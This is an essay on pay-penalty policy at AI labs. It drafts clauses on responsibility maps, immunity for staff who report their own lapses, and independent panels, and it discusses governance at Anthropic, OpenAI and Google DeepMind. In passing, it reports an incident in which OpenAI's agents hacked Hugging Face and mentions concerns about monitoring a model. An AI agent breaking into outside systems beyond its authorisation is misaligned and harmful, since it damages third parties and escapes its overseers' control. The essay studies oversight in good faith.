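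The last column is meant to prevent the lab from choosing scapegoats. If the head of evaluations asked for more computing time and the chief executive refused, responsibility for the unfinished test should move to the chief executive. The map should also name one person for each item, to avoid confusion like that between Credit Suisse's two co-heads over Archegos. The economics paper *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* analyses how declaring one person responsible can solve a free-rider problem that joint responsibility would create.

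A map goes out of date whenever someone changes jobs. The lab should keep every version and have the outgoing person give their successor a list of known problems. A new head of security could then have a fair amount of time to fix an inherited weakness, but couldn't claim years later not to have known about it. The map also shouldn't protect people it doesn't name. An engineer who fakes a test is at fault even if the head of evaluations is responsible for testing.

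The following clauses, also the author's draft, would add these points to the policy. The limits on team size and on the size of the cut are only suggestions.

14. After finding a breach, the committee must consider the pay of every manager above the people directly involved, up to the chief executive, and of anyone in a control function who should have caught the problem. It must record its reasons for penalising or not penalising each of them.
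15. The committee must base each person's share of a penalty on their fault and their power to prevent the failure. The company keeps any forfeited pay and may not distribute it to other staff.
16. If careless practice was common in a team of 20 people or fewer, the committee may cut the whole team's bonuses and new share grants for that year by up to 5%, despite clause 7. It must exempt anyone who reported the problem or objected before the committee's investigation began.
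17. An employee who could object to a release but not stop it may not lose pay because the release went ahead. The committee may still penalise that employee for careless or dishonest work, or for failing to pass on a known danger.
18. The board must approve a map of safety responsibilities and update it whenever a named person changes. A named person is not at fault for a failure that they lacked the power or resources to prevent, provided they told the board or the chief executive about the lack.

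## Penalising lapses without discouraging incident reports

A lab can penalise only the failures it knows about, and it learns of many of them from the people who could lose pay. Suppose an engineer notices that last month's safety test ran on the wrong version of a model, and nobody else has checked the logs. The penalty would be $200,000, and there is a 20% chance somebody else will find the mistake. On these invented figures, reporting it costs the engineer $200,000, while keeping quiet costs $40,000 on average.

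Doubling the penalty only widens the gap, from $160,000 to $320,000. Let *R* be the penalty for a lapse the employee reports, *H* the penalty for one the employee hides and somebody else finds, and *q* the chance that somebody finds it. Reporting is cheaper only if:

*R* < *qH*

If the penalty for a lapse is the same whether an engineer reports it or someone else discovers it, reporting never leaves the engineer better off financially. Many engineers would report it anyway because they care about safety, but a policy is poor if it costs them $160,000 to do so.

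Airlines and hospitals have the same problem, because pilots and nurses are often the only witnesses to their own mistakes. They usually adopt a "just culture", which leaves honest mistakes unpunished so that people report them, but punishes recklessness and concealment.

### Telling mistakes from recklessness

The psychologist James Reason described a substitution test in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The investigator imagines replacing the person who made the mistake with a colleague of similar training and experience, who sees only what that person could see at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blaming the individual is pointless, because a replacement would be likely to repeat the mistake.

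A lab could check this by giving a few engineers the same tools, the same deadline and the same two model files with nearly identical names, and asking which file they would have tested. If half of them pick the wrong file, the lab should fix the names.

The test is weak where everyone cuts corners. If a team always runs too few attempts, a member who does so will pass, because colleagues would have done the same. In that case the committee should look at the managers who let the habit form.

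David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought these ideas into American hospitals, sorts behaviour by what the person was thinking, with a different response for each kind.

| Behaviour | Example at a lab | Marx's response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: an unintended slip | An engineer loads the wrong model file | Support the person and fix the system |
| At-risk behaviour: a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see, or wrongly thinks justified | A reviewer skims test logs because they have always been fine | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
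| Recklessness: consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk | A manager switches off a filter before launch, knowing what it blocks | Punish |

Marx's standard is more lenient than clause 7 of the draft policy, which allows a penalty for carelessness. A reviewer who skims logs is careless but probably not reckless. The board could apply clause 7 to lapses that the lab discovers itself and Marx's standard to those that employees report. The reviewer would then have a good reason to report their own lapse.

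At-risk behaviour is hard to separate from recklessness because the same act can be either, depending on what the person knew. Anyone facing a penalty will say they thought the risk was small. The notes that staff write when they approve a launch or waive a safeguard help, because a manager who put the risk at 10% in those notes can't later claim to have seen none.

### Reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had reported it to their airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA,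 which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the FAA can still record a pilot's violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

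The system also gives pilots proof that they reported a lapse, in case they need it later, while keeping their reports anonymous. The form has a strip with the pilot's name on it, which NASA date-stamps and posts back without keeping a copy.

NASA has received about two million reports, which show that many people will describe their own errors when it is safe to do so. The reports can't be used to measure how often mistakes happen, because pilots choose what to send in.

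Denmark changed its law in 2001 after air traffic controllers said publicly that they kept quiet about incidents because they feared punishment. Controllers who report an incident within 72 hours are now safe from prosecution and discipline, except after accidents, sabotage or drug and alcohol abuse. Reports to the country's air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

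Immunity may not explain all of the sixtyfold increase in reports. The same law made reporting compulsory, with fines for failing to report, and controllers began to report minor events that nobody had previously counted. The increase also doesn't prove that flying in Denmark became safer. But a rise that large means the service had been managing its risks with very little idea of what its controllers saw.

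The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, in force for airlines since November 2015, is the closest precedent for a pay policy because it binds employers. The American immunity binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of a pilot's mistake could still discipline the pilot unless it has agreed not to. The European rules forbid employers to penalise staff on the basis of an occurrence report, and they protect both the person who files the report and the people it mentions. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone severely disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility. Each company must also consult its staff on internal just culture rules.

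### Do pay incentives suppress reports?

Many employers have paid bonuses for low injury rates, which gives workers a reason to hide injuries. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of whether such programs affect reporting, and neither detected an effect. Several experts nevertheless told the agency that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting.

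Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,000 American apprentice carpenters and found that injury reporting was about 50% less common where workers faced discipline for getting hurt, but had little connection with bonus schemes. Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) found that fewer than 5% of the industrial workers they studied had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although over 85% had symptoms they blamed on the job. The workers gave fear of reprisal as one reason for not reporting. Managers aiming for no reported injuries had also put obstacles in their way.

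Malus is closer to discipline than to a missed bonus, because the lab takes away pay the employee already expects to receive and blames the employee for the lapse. The carpenters' survey therefore suggests that a lab should worry more about malus discouraging reports than about safety scores in the annual bonus doing so, though a carpenter's hand injury is very different from an engineer's skipped test.

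Frequent reports can also be a good sign. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies teams, compared hospital units and found that units with better-regarded nurse managers recorded more drug errors. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes.

### What Anthropic promises people who report

Anthropic has a written policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the current version of which dates from February 2026. It protects people who report a suspected breach in good faith and forbids retaliation, including pay cuts. It also provides for discipline, up to dismissal.

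AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy because it covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic covers other misconduct in separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. AIWI thinks research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models can probably use the channel too.

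An engineer who reports a colleague's skipped test is fairly well protected on paper. Protection is less certain for an engineer who reports their own. The company isn't allowed to cut their pay for making the report, but the policy leaves open whether it may cut their pay for the skipped test, which it might never have discovered without the report. To the engineer, the two cuts would amount to the same thing. Reporting anonymously doesn't help much unless the engineer can later prove they sent the report, as American pilots can.

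California law also leaves unclear whether staff can be penalised for a breach they report themselves. It protects certain staff at AI developers who report serious dangers or breaches of SB 53. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. An engineer who confessed to a breach could argue that the company would have done nothing without the confession. But the law wasn't written as an amnesty, and the lab would reply that it penalised the breach. A pay policy should settle the question before it reaches court.

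### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work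 with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. It has not published details of what the three did.

The three gave their side in a joint letter and in posts on X on 8 October. Korbak said that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI objected that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual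 property and called the reasons given for the dismissals a pretext. In the letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

Wang's case is the most relevant to self-reporting. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and its IT staff did not remove that access when she asked. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other critics of the company, Koch (2026) adds Wang's claim that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

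Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is true. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing private messages or weakening its position in a lawsuit. The three may not know everything the company found, and they have an interest in how people see their dismissal.

If the three are right, OpenAI used a rule about information to punish people for working closely with outsiders on safety. A compensation committee under the same management could misuse a pay policy just as easily, because almost anyone who investigates an incident handles sensitive information and could break a rule about it.

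If OpenAI is right, it dismissed three people for repeated breaches unrelated to their views, but their former colleagues cannot verify this. They have heard Wang's detailed account of reporting a mistake at once, and a general statement from the company about policies. An engineer who has just found their own mistake will probably give more weight to Wang's account. The letter warned that abrupt dismissals were making staff afraid to speak, which can happen even if every dismissal was justified.

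Dismissal can also work as a pay penalty. Staff who leave a lab usually lose their unvested shares, so a manager can take those shares away by firing someone, while a committee would need evidence and a hearing to cancel them through malus. OpenAI's staff have particular reason to notice this, because until 2024 its exit agreements said that people who criticised the company after leaving could lose their vested equity. A lab that wants staff to trust its pay policy has to apply the same protections when it dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety concern.

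### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

On 3 October David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, announced his resignation in an Atlantic article, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The article had no reported connection with the dismissals. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

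He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

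OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That week it had shelved the launch of a model that failed the company's safety tests, which is some evidence for its claim.

Robinson was close to the work, but he was one employee describing a large company he had just decided to leave. He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, and he blamed the pace at which the company moves "from one launch to the next". If he is right, many of the resulting lapses would pass Reason's substitution test, because another competent engineer with the same deadline would have made them too. Taking those engineers' shares wouldn't slow the launches, and it would discourage incident reports. A company that relies on trial and error needs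 those reports quickly so that it can fix problems after release.

### Immunity for prompt self-reports

The simplest protection is to promise that people who promptly report their own lapse will not lose pay for it. In the example at the start of this section, this promise cuts the engineer's cost of reporting from $200,000 to nothing, while staying silent still costs $40,000.

A lab that grants immunity to staff who promptly report their own lapses should exclude deliberate violations, as the American system for pilots does. Otherwise, a team racing a competitor could deliberately test its model on a dangerous task five times instead of fifty, launch on time, collect its bonuses and confess the next morning. The test plan will usually show whether the other 45 attempts were left out by accident. The lab should also take back any bonus that depended on the lapse, so that nobody profits from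 confessing.

Some people would still pass off a deliberate shortcut as a slip. The lab can tolerate a few such cases because it learns that the test was bad while it can still withdraw the model. Under a stricter policy, it might keep the right to penalise these people but never learn about the bad test.

Immunity also shouldn't go only to the first person who confesses, as it often does in cartel investigations. That would encourage teammates to compete to be the first to tell the head of safety. Competition authorities want to break cartels up, but a test team has to keep working together afterwards. American pilots on the same flight can each file a report and qualify for immunity.

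### Heavier penalties for concealment

The lab could instead leave the penalty for a reported lapse unchanged and greatly increase the penalty for hiding one. The table shows how large that penalty would have to be to satisfy *R* < *qH*.

| Penalty for a reported lapse | Hiding must cost more than this if 20% of hidden lapses come to light | If 5% come to light |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1 million | $4 million |
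| $50,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| $0 | $0 | $0 |

An engineer with $600,000 of unvested pay can't forfeit $1 million of it, so severe penalties alone fail in the first row, even at the higher rate of discovery. Severe penalties work much better when people who report face a small penalty or none.

Severe penalties for concealment can also discourage people from confessing late. Someone who panics and says nothing for a week has already concealed a lapse, and if the penalty for that is everything they own in the company, they have a strong reason to keep hiding it. The lab can avoid this by also reducing the penalty for people who confess late, as long as they do so before it opens its own investigation.

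Another objection is that frightened staff will report every trivial problem to protect themselves, burying the serious ones. That is a real problem, but it is better than having too few reports, because the lab can hire people to sort them. It is harder to tell whether someone concealed a problem or failed to notice it, so the committee should require evidence that the person knew, such as a message or an altered log, before it imposes the heavier penalty.

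### Separate inquiries for learning and for pay

After an incident, a lab needs staff to talk freely about what they did, and they won't if the same interview can cost them their shares. International aviation rules make prevention the sole aim of an accident investigation and leave blame to other proceedings. A lab could likewise have one team find out how the incident happened and let the compensation committee open its own case, without access to what staff told that team.

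This arrangement may let a guilty person escape. If an engineer tells the learning team that she knew the filter was off, and there is no other record of it, the committee will never hear the best evidence. But she would have been unlikely to admit this to the committee anyway, so the lab loses little by keeping her confession from it. The committee can still use logs, messages, test plans and its own interviews. The promise shouldn't protect anyone who lied to the learning team or caused harm on purpose.

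The separation between the learning team and the committee won't be complete. If the learning team publishes a report saying that a test ran on the wrong model, the committee will know which log to open. The team can reduce this problem by identifying people by role instead of name, but can't remove it in a lab where everyone knows who runs the tests.

A lab's promise is also weaker than an airline's, because no statute backs it. A court or regulator could demand the interview notes regardless of what the lab told its staff. The lab should tell people this before the interview, since they will trust the lab less if they find out afterwards.

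### Exempting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as a model accessing a system it shouldn't have but going no further. Exempting near misses from pay penalties would encourage staff to report them, so the lab could learn about problems before they cause serious harm.

A general exemption, though, would make pay depend on luck. If two managers recklessly switched off the same filter on their models and an attacker found only one of the models, the managers would be treated very differently. The policy would then build in the outcome bias that reviewers are supposed to avoid. The exemption would also conflict with clause 1(c), under which an event counts even if nobody was hurt.

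The exemption for near misses is the weakest of the four designs, and a lab that adopts immunity for self-reports has little need of it. Its defenders can argue that near misses are far more common than disasters, and that the information they provide is worth letting off a few reckless people. This is persuasive for near misses that somebody reports, but it gives no reason to spare a manager who said nothing and whose near miss was found in an audit a year later. The lab should therefore protect the report, as it would for any other lapse, and still let the near miss open a case.

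### Clauses for the policy

The following clauses, again the author's draft, combine the first three designs. The time limits and the reduction for late reports are only suggestions.

19. An employee who reports their own lapse to the head of safety or the board within two working days of noticing it may not lose deferred pay for it. This protection does not cover deliberate or reckless conduct, or a lapse that the company was already investigating. The company may still withhold any bonus that depended on the lapse.
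20. If the employee reports later than that, but before an investigation begins, the penalty may be at most half of what the committee would otherwise impose.
21. The committee may impose a heavier penalty for concealment only on evidence that the employee knew of the lapse and chose to hide it.
22. The committee may not use what an employee told an inquiry whose purpose was to learn from the incident, unless the employee lied to it or caused harm on purpose.
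23. If the company dismisses an employee, or cuts their pay, within 12 months of their making a safety report, it must give them specific written reasons. They may share these with colleagues after the company removes details that would endanger security or another person's privacy. Unvested shares stay frozen until the committee has confirmed that the report was not the reason.

Clause 19 doesn't exempt executives from the automatic cut in clause 6. If reporting earned an exemption, a chief executive could avoid the cut by being the first to announce a disaster that the company would have to announce anyway.

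## Choosing who decides

The draft clauses so far give nearly every decision to the compensation committee. Its members may own shares whose price depends on the verdict, and may sit on a board with the executive whose conduct is in question. A lab should therefore choose who will judge these cases before the first one arises, because afterwards everyone will know whom each candidate is likely to favour.

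### Three separate jobs

In a pay case, an investigator first finds out which test ran, on which model, and who saw the result. Somebody must then rule on whether a listed event happened and who was at fault. Finally, somebody must decide how much each person loses, which requires knowing their equity and the policy's limits.

If the same people do all three, their worries about the penalty can affect their view of the facts. Suppose a careless researcher has $40 million of unvested shares, and the committee fears she will leave if it takes any of them. The easiest way to keep her is to call the evidence unclear. If someone else had already ruled that she was careless, the committee could still choose a small penalty, but it would have to give its reasons, and the lab would have an honest record of what went wrong.

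### Five tests of independence

The board can ask five questions about anyone who might do one of these jobs.

The people who decide will find it hard to rule against the chief executive if the chief executive can appoint, pay or remove them. A single fixed term helps, because nobody can shorten it as a punishment or renew it as a reward.

**Do they hold equity?** Stock exchange rules are little help here. On Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, the board itself determines which directors are independent, and Securities Law Blog explains that owning stock is not enough to disqualify one. Yet if a director owns $20 million of shares, and a public finding against the chief executive would lower the price by 5%, voting for that finding costs the director $1 million. (These figures are invented.)

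Anyone who approved the decision under review should not judge it, because people tend to defend their own decisions. The same applies to anyone who could have blocked a launch and chose not to.

**What can they see?** An investigator needs logs, messages and interviews, and shouldn't have to ask the people under investigation for them.

**Can anyone overrule them?** Someone may be able to in practice, even if the documents don't allow it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns.

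The table applies the tests to eight candidates at a typical lab.

| Candidate | Appointed by | Holds equity | Part in the decision | Access | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Board | A great deal | Usually approved it | Full | Board |
| Head of safety | Chief executive | Usually | Often approved it or could have objected | Good | Chief executive |
| Safety team | Head of safety | Usually | Ran or reviewed the tests | Good for its own work | Head of safety |
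| Compensation committee | Board | Often | Usually none | Whatever managers supply | Full board |
| Board safety committee | Board | Often | May have reviewed the launch | Good, through safety staff | Full board |
| Controlling trust or foundation | Varies | Varies | Occasionally approved it | Limited | Varies |
| Outside panel or arbitrator | Whoever the policy names | None, if the policy forbids it | None | Whatever the policy guarantees | A court, on narrow grounds |
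| Regulator | Government | None | None | Legal powers, where they exist | Courts |

Another reason to divide the work is that people who had no part in the decision usually know the least about it, and those with the best access to information usually helped make it.

No American regulator is responsible for setting pay penalties at AI labs, though a regulator seems the most independent choice. Even in British banking, the regulator writes the rules and checks the records, but each bank decides its own cases. A regulator can still help find facts, because it may be able to compel answers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident and that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a lab can't control when such an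 inquiry will end or whether it will cover individuals.

### Safety staff as witnesses

The safety team often understands a failure better than anyone else, which is a reason to let it judge these cases. British bank guidance gives the equivalent staff a large role but does not make them the judges. Under the guidance on the PRA Rulebook, a bank should specify which roles and committees report, escalate and decide cases. It should also make sure that control functions, including risk, compliance, internal audit and legal, "provide relevant information and contribute to discussions as required".

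Under the guidance, a bank's remuneration and risk committees should receive relevant material after a serious failure, which might include a root-cause analysis and independent opinions from risk and audit staff. If risk and compliance staff take no part in decisions on other people's pay, the guidance treats this as a possible sign that they lack the authority the rules require.

There are good reasons not to give safety staff a vote as well. The guidance lists senior control staff among the people who may be responsible for a failure. A head of safety who approved a weak test plan would be judging their own work. A reviewer who objected to the launch and lost the argument would have a reason to find fault, because that finding would prove them right.

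Making safety staff the judges would also discourage engineers from reporting their own mistakes to them. The safety team's own pay is another problem. British rules are meant to stop business units from having undue influence over the pay of control staff, which is particularly important, according to the guidance, when those staff work inside the units they check. Safety researchers at a lab often work alongside the people building the model.

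Experts can explain as witnesses what a test measured, whether ten attempts were enough, and what they told managers before the launch. Others can then question that evidence, which is harder when the expert is also the judge.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It has also divided control between a trust and the company's founders.

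Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty.

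The seven founders have 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. They hold it through one special share, which belongs to a company they own together. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can decide how to vote it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' majority, which ends only after their company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

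The trustees pass the equity test better than almost anyone else at a lab. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* suggests that the trust could ensure that the company's leaders are "incentivized to carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks". A pay policy is an obvious way to do that, but the trustees couldn't run one themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share-sale filing gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They could instead elect directors who favour a policy and remove directors who refuse to apply it.

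The trustees also depend on the board for much of their information. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes their right to advance notice of certain important board actions. If that right also covered pay penalties for executives, the trustees could object before a decision became final.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Overruling the trust over one pay case would be drastic, but the people who could attempt this are the ones whose pay is at risk, so the trustees might hesitate to back a large penalty for a popular founder.

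Outside shareholders could do little to help. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that investors who want to sue to enforce the trust agreement need at least 10% of the relevant votes, which they must have held for a year and must keep until the lawsuit ends. At Anthropic's size, that means a stake worth tens of billions of dollars.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or an independent compensation committee, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. Anthropic has used this status to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. She also chairs the board. Anthropic may choose to keep executives off its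 compensation committee, but Nasdaq wouldn't require it to. Audit committee members must still be independent, so that committee would be a safer choice for appointing an investigator.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the board before the flotation. The way they were appointed therefore counts in their favour. Whether they could judge a particular case depends on who approved the model.

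Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But Sharma notes that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. If a model approved this way then caused a disaster, the chief executive, the directors and the trustees would all have shared in the decision under review, so Anthropic would have to find a judge outside the company.

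Before the company went public, when one of the board's seven seats was vacant, the chief executive could also break tied votes. If that rule still applies, the pay policy should suspend it for cases involving an executive.

Even a trust with strong powers depends on its trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a task is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore share the company's original aims or be reluctant to oppose the founders.

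### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove all the corporation's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

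On paper, this gives the committee more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trustees have. The weakness is that the foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 people on the foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The agreement required the foundation to add one such director within a year, and it did so about six weeks early.

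If the company's directors let an executive keep all his shares after a serious failure and someone appealed to the foundation, nine of the 11 people hearing the appeal could have taken part in the original decision. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals did. But she said of the shared directors that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation has a similar conflict, because it has more to spend on its charitable work when the company's shares rise.

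The critics also list directors' business ties. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Adam D'Angelo, another director, has a stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Directors with such ties should declare them at the start of a safety case and withdraw if the case affects the other company, though the ties don't show that either man would judge a case unfairly.

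For releases, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. Neither should judge a launch that went wrong. The Safety and Security Committee would be a good judge if it didn't review the launch, but if it did and didn't use its power to stop it, it shares responsibility for the result.

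Kolter and Christiano could be useful on a panel that judges pay cases, provided the safety committee played no part in the launch. The foundation would have to give them that role, since the committee's reported powers concern safety procedures and releases. The committee would also need to publish more about how it uses its powers. Aprill also told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is governed, because companies don't have to disclose much.

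### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain research team in 2023. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, is a division of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported.

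No trust or foundation oversees Google DeepMind, so the natural place for a pay policy is Alphabet's board. Its compensation committee, made up of outside directors, sets the pay of Alphabet's top executives. Those directors are not closely involved in individual model launches, so they would seldom be judging their own decisions. But they would also find it harder to learn what happened, because reports have to pass through the management of both the lab and Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes through special shares, and could replace directors who displeased them.

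The equity test gives an unusual result for Alphabet. The company earns most of its money from advertising, so a safety failure at its lab might barely move the share price. An Alphabet director would therefore lose less by ruling against the lab's leaders than a director of Anthropic or OpenAI would. But the lab's staff would also lose little through their own shares, so a separate pay penalty matters more.

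Alphabet's audit committee could appoint an outside investigator who reports to the committee without going through Google's management. A panel could then rule on responsibility as it would at any other lab.

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI has shown how a company can use control over vested pay against its critics. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that staff who left the company could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or signed and later broke the agreement. They also had to keep the agreement itself secret.

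Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. The company's documents also let it exclude former staff from tender offers, which could leave them with valuable shares they could not sell.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the term should not have been in the documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company papers, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, even if they had not signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless that promise was mutual, and removed the term from its exit papers.

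If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet. The policy was a clawback triggered by criticism, and it fails nearly all the tests of independence. Management wrote the terms, had the power to enforce them and had an interest in silencing critics. No independent body had to approve a forfeiture. OpenAI reversed the policy after press reports and public anger, which a junior engineer with an unpublicised complaint can't count on.

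A safety clawback would give a lab much the same legal power over vested shares. Staff who remember 2024 will want to know what stops managers from using it the same way. The policy should therefore say that criticism can never trigger a clawback, and should require a ruling by someone outside management before the lab takes any vested pay. It should also forbid the lab from blocking share sales as punishment, because being unable to sell shares could hurt a former employee almost as much as losing them.

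### The case against outsiders

Outsiders know less about AI development than the people they would judge. A retired judge won't know whether fifty attempts at a test are normal, and may believe whoever explains it best, which will often be the company. But courts decide medical and engineering cases by hearing experts from both sides, and safety staff can give evidence in pay cases. Much of a case also depends on ordinary questions, such as who read a warning and what they did next. The panel should include at least one person with technical experience, or it won't know which records to ask for.

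Labs also worry, with reason, that a panel could help an attacker by leaking an unreleased model's weaknesses. Yet OpenAI gave access to METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, after the July 2026 incident, and Anthropic let METR read its private risk report. A panel needs logs and messages more than model weights, and it could read those records at the lab. The greater danger is that the lab will use secrecy to hide embarrassing evidence, so the panel should see the original documents and the lab should have a say only in what the panel publishes.

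The evidence on speed is mixed. Inquiries led by the companies' own directors with hired law firms took seven months at Wells Fargo and four at Credit Suisse, so having directors run a case doesn't make it quick. A standing panel would at least avoid spending the first weeks choosing its members. If the lab freezes vesting during the case, it can still cancel the shares after a delay, though the wait is hard on an innocent person who can't sell them.

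The most serious objection is that whoever judges the staff may depend on the lab for future work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm earns $2 million per inquiry and has an 80% chance of getting the next one. A harsh report that lowered that chance to 40% would cost the firm $800,000 in expected income. That prospect can affect what the firm writes even if nobody threatens it. The field is also small, and a researcher who judges a lab's staff this year may hope to work there next year.

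A lab can reduce the problem by paying panel members a fixed fee for a single term and barring them from other work for the lab during the term and for two years afterward. Someone outside management should choose them. These terms would put off some good candidates, especially researchers who rely on labs for access to models. The lab would also still be paying the panel.

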